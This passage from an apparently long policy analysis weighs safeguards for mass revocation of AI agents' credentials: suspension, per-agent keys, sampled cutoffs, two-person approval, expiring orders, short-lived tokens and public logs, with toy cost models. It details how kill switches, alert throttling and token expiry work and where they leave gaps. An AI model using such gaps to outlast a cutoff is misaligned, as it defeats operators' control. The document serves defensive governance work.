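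The model also gives a limit on how long to wait for a review. Suppose a flagged agent has a 1% chance of being harmful, and if it is harmful, it has done $100 of damage so far. Suppose also that a wrongful cutoff costs the operator $500. Cutting the agent off immediately then has an expected cost of $495 (99% of $500). The expected cost of waiting is 1% of the additional damage, and it reaches $495 after about four and a half hours. If the damage so far is $10,000, the limit falls to 77 minutes. Both limits assume that the review always reaches the right answer.

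Only some limits make anybody wait before the cutoff.

| Limit | Wait before the cutoff | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension before revocation | None | In use, but tested only in small experiments |
| Separate credentials for each agent | None | Small experiments |
| Cutoff by credential type | Until staff know which type leaked | In use at GitHub, no published results |
| Cutoff by request, session, agent or account | Until staff review the alert | On sale, with only the vendor's claims |
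| A small sample first | Until staff have checked the sample | In use for software changes, not known for revocations |
| Approval by two people or organisations | Until the second one answers | Proposed |
| Orders that expire | None | In use in courts, proposed for AI |
| Advance lists of services that need a fallback | None, if the list is ready | Proposed, though certificate authorities hold related drills |
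| Short-lived credentials | Up to the credential's lifetime | In use for certificates, simulated for agents |
| Public log of cutoffs | None | Parts of it in use |

The limits without a wait suit fast incidents. Sampling and second approvals suit slow ones, unless somebody suspends the agents first.

Too few cutoffs may be a bigger problem than too many, which is a reasonable argument against adding any delay. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify the reports in a public database of AI incidents, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 cases. But people report incidents that did harm, so a system that somebody stopped early is less likely to appear in the database. Where the system was an AI agent, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop it, and requiring a second signature wouldn't have made that worse.

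### Suspending first

When an agent is suspended, the review time no longer counts as delay in the model, because the agent is stopped while people investigate. An innocent operator bears the cost of the pause. At the earlier price of $2 per half hour, pausing the agent with $100 of possible damage is better than letting it run if the review will take more than about 80 minutes. With $10,000 of possible damage, pausing is better from the start.

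An agent suspended by mistake stays offline until somebody decides to restore it, so a shop whose agent stops on Friday evening may be without it until Monday. MuleSoft, the Salesforce company that sells an agent kill switch, promises that a single "Restore" returns an agent to the exact state it held before, so that a false positive causes "a few seconds of downtime". That figure leaves out the time before somebody decides to restore the agent.

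MuleSoft's product doesn't remove the wait before the cutoff either. According to *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a person has to review a flagged agent before the software quarantines it. By default, the software doesn't repeat the same alert about the same agent for an hour. If the person on duty misses the first alert, the harm in the fast incident quadruples before the next one.

This is a sensible protection against false alarms, but it removes the main advantage of a suspension, that staff can act before they are sure. An automatic pause followed by a quick review would suit fast incidents better. However, an attacker could keep triggering pauses, so the provider should check repeated alerts about the same agent especially carefully.

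Suspension alone is also not enough if a thief has copied the bookshop's key, because lifting it would let the thief back in. The provider should issue the shop a new key and then revoke the old one.

Several proposals add steps milder than suspension. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) would have operators slow an agent down, then pause it, then isolate it from sensitive systems, and shut it down permanently only in critical cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches the response to the severity of the incident. The draft AI Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives lists steps short of suspension, including slowing a model's output, limiting its users' access and disabling a single capability. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's powers when a full stop would cause large losses, with notice periods that the parties agree on in advance.

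The courier could cap the bookshop's agent at 20 collections a day and leave the account open. In the toy model, slowing an attack so that the harm doubles every hour reduces the five-hour multiplier from 1,024 to 32. A cap on the number of actions doesn't help against one very large payment, so the provider would also have to cap amounts.

### Making the cutoff smaller

Separate credentials let a provider stop one agent without cutting off the others. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, each agent had its own signed identity. The system cut off three attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after serving them a planted key and refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access.

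Giving each agent its own key seems to add very little computing time. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built a system in which each agent has its own key and can pass on only part of its authority. The checks added 2.35 milliseconds to a job done by several cooperating agents, or 0.086% of the total time. The administrative burden is larger, because the vendor with 300 shops would have to issue, renew and protect 300 identities.

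Separate identities also work only if services check them. Prakash cites a security scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which required authentication. If agents pass stolen credentials around, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, revoking one identity leaves them with others.

Since August 2026, GitHub's customers have been able to revoke credentials by type. Previously, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, its emergency controls acted on all of a user's credentials at once. An administrator can now, for example, delete everyone's personal access tokens without affecting the SSH keys that developers use to log in from their own machines. In a theft like the one from Drift, which held a single kind of token for its customers' accounts, this could avoid disrupting a lot of unrelated work.

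Revoking credentials by type works only if the administrator knows what the thief took. If malware has copied both types, revoking one leaves the thief with the other. The narrow first cutoffs in the Drift case show how easily a company can underestimate a theft. Credential type is also a crude way to find bad agents, since honest and malicious agents may both use personal access tokens. GitHub records each action and emails the affected users, but it hasn't published how many credentials its customers have spared by revoking only one type.

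MuleSoft's switch can also block less than a whole company account, but only if the company has registered each agent under a separate name and set up the blocking rule on every gateway it wants to protect. The detector and the switch must also identify agents in the same way, with names that match exactly. In an emergency, a company that hasn't made these preparations may only be able to reliably stop the whole account.

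A narrow cutoff can be automatic when the fault is easy to recognise. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes software that disables an agent once the same records have triggered it too often. The feature is meant to save customers money on runaway agents, and a wrongful cutoff stops only one agent. But other agents may depend on that one, and the company needs something like VERA to work out which of them should stop too.

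### Trying the cutoff on a small sample

Cloudflare now tests many changes on a small part of its network before releasing them everywhere. It adopted this practice after two outages in which a faulty change spread worldwide almost at once. The first was the bot-detection failure of November 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that the second, on 5 December, affected about 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for 25 minutes.

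Under the new system, software watches for errors as a change spreads and automatically reverses the change if it detects any. Cloudflare sends changes to one of its services to free customers first. It started more than 50 of these rollouts in a single week, so the method is practical. The company expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems caught it.

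Testing on a small sample first is harder with revocations than with software updates. If an update breaks a website, errors rise and monitoring software can detect them. But a revoked agent's requests fail whether or not it was harmful, so someone has to examine the agents in the sample to find out whether revoking them was right.

The sample can be small, though. In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged 10,099 agents, of which only 99 were harmful. If 20 reviewers checked 40 of the flagged agents at random, spending ten minutes on each, they would finish in 20 minutes and most likely find one harmful agent or none. With a good detector, with a precision of 91%, they would find about 36 harmful ones. They could therefore recognise a faulty rule before cutting off 10,000 innocent operators.

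During those 20 minutes, the harm in the fast incident would grow by 59%, and the first cutoffs might warn the attackers. The provider could avoid both by suspending all the flagged agents while it checks the sample. Innocent operators would lose the use of their agents for 20 minutes, which is far better than two weeks in a queue.

The sample should be random. If revocations started with free customers, as makes commercial sense for software updates, most of the mistakes would fall on the smallest operators, who are least able to complain.

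### Asking a second person or organisation

Requiring two people to approve a mass cutoff would mainly protect against a rogue employee, a stolen administrator account or an official who has found one compliant manager. It would also catch some honest mistakes. If each person approved 5% of bad cutoffs, and they judged independently, both would approve only 0.25%.

Two approvers probably wouldn't judge independently, since they would see the same alert and might answer to the same boss. Requiring both to approve also blocks more cutoffs that should go ahead. If each approver wrongly refused 10% of those, and their errors were independent, the rule would block 19%.

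Waiting ten minutes for a second approver increases the harm in the fast incident by about a quarter, but waiting five hours for one who is asleep multiplies it by 1,024. A better rule would let one person suspend agents for an hour and require a second to extend the suspension or revoke the credentials. One person could then act immediately in an emergency, but a manager acting alone couldn't shut a critic out for long.

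Approval from a second organisation is more independent but takes longer. The AI Kill Switch Act requires only consultation with other officials.

Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The same limit would hinder both an official trying to use revocation to silence a campaign and a provider trying to use it to stop a real attack.

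During Cloudflare's outages, only a handful of people could use its emergency access, which partly depended on the network they were trying to repair. The company then set up backup access to 18 important services, made it available to more people and held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026. A provider that requires two approvals should likewise make sure that both people can log in when the usual system is down.

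### Orders that expire

Perez wants emergency orders to lapse after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. Officials would also have to give their reasons, set the conditions for restarting the system and name who may certify that the company has met them. The AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit or restart conditions. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop AI, and none of these fully covers when a system may restart.

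An expiry date doesn't delay a revocation, so it can be used in even the most urgent incidents. It mainly helps people whom an authority has cut off and forgotten. Italy, for example, had nearly permanent blocks on addresses that had passed to new owners. Blocks that lapsed after 30 days would have freed most of those owners without anybody having to notice the mistake.

If an official misses the deadline to renew a revocation order, a harmful agent could start running again. A busy office might also renew every order without reviewing it, which would make the expiry date pointless. Requiring new evidence for each renewal makes automatic renewal less likely but takes more staff time.

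Expiry also works only with suspensions. If the provider has revoked the bookshop's key, it stays revoked after the order ends. The order's length also has to reflect what the target stands to lose, since even a short order can outlast an election campaign.

### Preparing fallbacks

DigiCert had no advance list of essential services in 2024. Such a list would let a provider spare a hospital's agents, or move them to another model, without debating the decision during the emergency.

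Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running when their AI stops. A hospital, for example, would still have to be able to decide which patients to treat first. No existing law requires this. It would be expensive, because staff would have to practise work that the agents normally do, and a backup model from the same provider may be shut down too.

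Every operator would like to be on the protected list, so someone would have to check their claims to a place on it. Attackers would also prefer to hide behind an agent that the provider hesitates to stop. Listing should therefore give an operator a working backup rather than immunity from cutoffs.

Certificate authorities already rehearse mass revocation. Let's Encrypt, for example, simulates one every year because Mozilla requires it (Let's Encrypt, 2026). In the 2026 exercise, it invented a rule violation, stopped issuing certificates on its test system, and planned to tell customers' software to renew the affected certificates immediately, before it revoked them. The exercise didn't involve real certificates, so it tests the authority's staff and software more than its customers' readiness.

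Another of Perez's proposals would give all the slower limits time to work. For certain actions, the law could require a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the bookshop's payments took a day to become final, a five-hour review would do much less harm, because somebody could still cancel the payments. Suppliers would wait a day for their money, so Perez would require the delay only for actions dangerous enough to justify it.

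### Credentials that lapse by themselves

A provider can stop an agent that uses short-lived credentials by refusing to renew its token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. In the toy model, a cutoff that takes five minutes to work adds at most 12% to the harm, whereas waiting for a one-hour token to expire can quadruple it.

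A fast agent can still do a lot in five minutes. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per time step and counted how many it could complete after losing its authority.

| Way of ending access | Unauthorised operations |
| --- | --- |
| Token expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Revocation message arrives after 5 steps | 500 |
| Token allows 50 uses | At most 50 |

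These results follow from simple multiplication, so the simulation mostly confirms that the software works. But it gives a good reason to limit a token by uses as well as by time. Parakhin estimates that the extra renewals add 2–10% overhead. Fifty uses may still be far too many for an agent that makes large payments. Zhu and Wang point out that expiry, like revocation, can leave active the tokens and scheduled jobs that the agent has already created.

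Let's Encrypt, run by the non-profit ISRG, offers certificates that last only six days, partly because revocation "doesn't work very well", according to ISRG's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing them every two to three days.

The drawback of short-lived credentials is that everyone who uses them depends on the issuer staying online. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates because of a technical fault, which Encryption Consulting reports took about two and a half hours to resolve. mySites.guru (2026) explains that a halt of a few hours rarely hurts customers with 90-day certificates, because most renew with 30 days left, and that customers with six-day certificates were the most exposed. Even they would normally have had about three days left before their certificates expired. In an outage of the same length, agents with five-minute tokens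 would all have stopped within five minutes, even though nobody had ordered a mass cutoff.

Such failures happen often enough to matter. Let's Encrypt's incident list includes a "complete API outage" in July 2025 and another outage in December. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), long-running agents are especially hard to fit into this system because they have to renew their credentials so often.

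A service that can't reach the issuer must either trust old information or refuse requests. Cloudflare prefers to keep using its last working settings, which makes sense for keeping websites online. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes that a system unable to check for revocations should refuse all high-consequence actions. Under that rule, the bookshop's agent might still compare couriers' prices during an outage but couldn't pay a courier. This seems a good compromise, although an attacker who could take the issuer offline could then stop everyone's payments.

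Short token lifetimes also make it easy to cut somebody off quietly. An official who wants to stop the bookshop's agent could ask the provider not to renew its token. The provider would have no revocation to record, and the bookseller would see only a failed renewal. During the May halt, customers' software received a standard "service unavailable" error, and a provider could send the same error to one unwanted customer. AI chips that need regular authorisation to keep running would have the same weakness on a much larger scale. Providers should therefore have to treat a refusal to renew as a cutoff and give the customer a reason and a way to appeal.

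### A public log

Few of these limits have published error rates. A public log could fix that by recording when each mass cutoff happened, who ordered it and why, how many agents it stopped, how many of those the provider later restored, and how long that took. Staff could fill in the log afterwards, so it wouldn't slow anything down. It would let outsiders compare providers and give a provider some reason to care about the $500 that a wrongful cutoff costs a shop.

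Parts of this exist. Let's Encrypt publishes its incidents, and Anthropic publishes totals of bans and successful appeals, though the totals don't show how long people waited. MuleSoft and GitHub keep records for customers' own administrators. California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the state, but Perez notes that neither state publishes the individual reports. Those laws cover dangerous behaviour by AI, so a provider that wrongly stopped 10,000 harmless agents might have nothing to report.

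A log can mislead if providers write it themselves. MuleSoft links its records cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. Ghifiardi's test system did the same, but Ghifiardi acknowledges that somebody able to replace the whole record could recompute the links. An outside organisation should therefore hold a copy. The log should also show when services began refusing the agents, not just when the provider sent the order. Liu and colleagues showed how far apart these two times can be, and they recorded confirmations from 1,024 gateways on one machine in under four seconds.

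Publishing names would harm the people the log should protect. If the bookshop appeared under "suspected fraud", customers might stay away even after the provider had cleared it. A list of suspended political campaigns would help their opponents. Providers could publish only totals, but then nobody could see whether one party's agents had stopped far more often than another's. Small totals can also identify people, since a town may have only one bookshop that uses an agent.

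One workable arrangement is for the provider to publish revocation totals, give each operator its own full log entry, and let an independent auditor examine the rest of the log. The auditor could check whether the provider had punished only 1 of 1,000 customers who did the same thing. Operators could also send the auditor records of their failed renewals. If a bookshop reported a failed renewal and the provider's log showed no outage at that time, the auditor could ask why the bookshop's token had lapsed.
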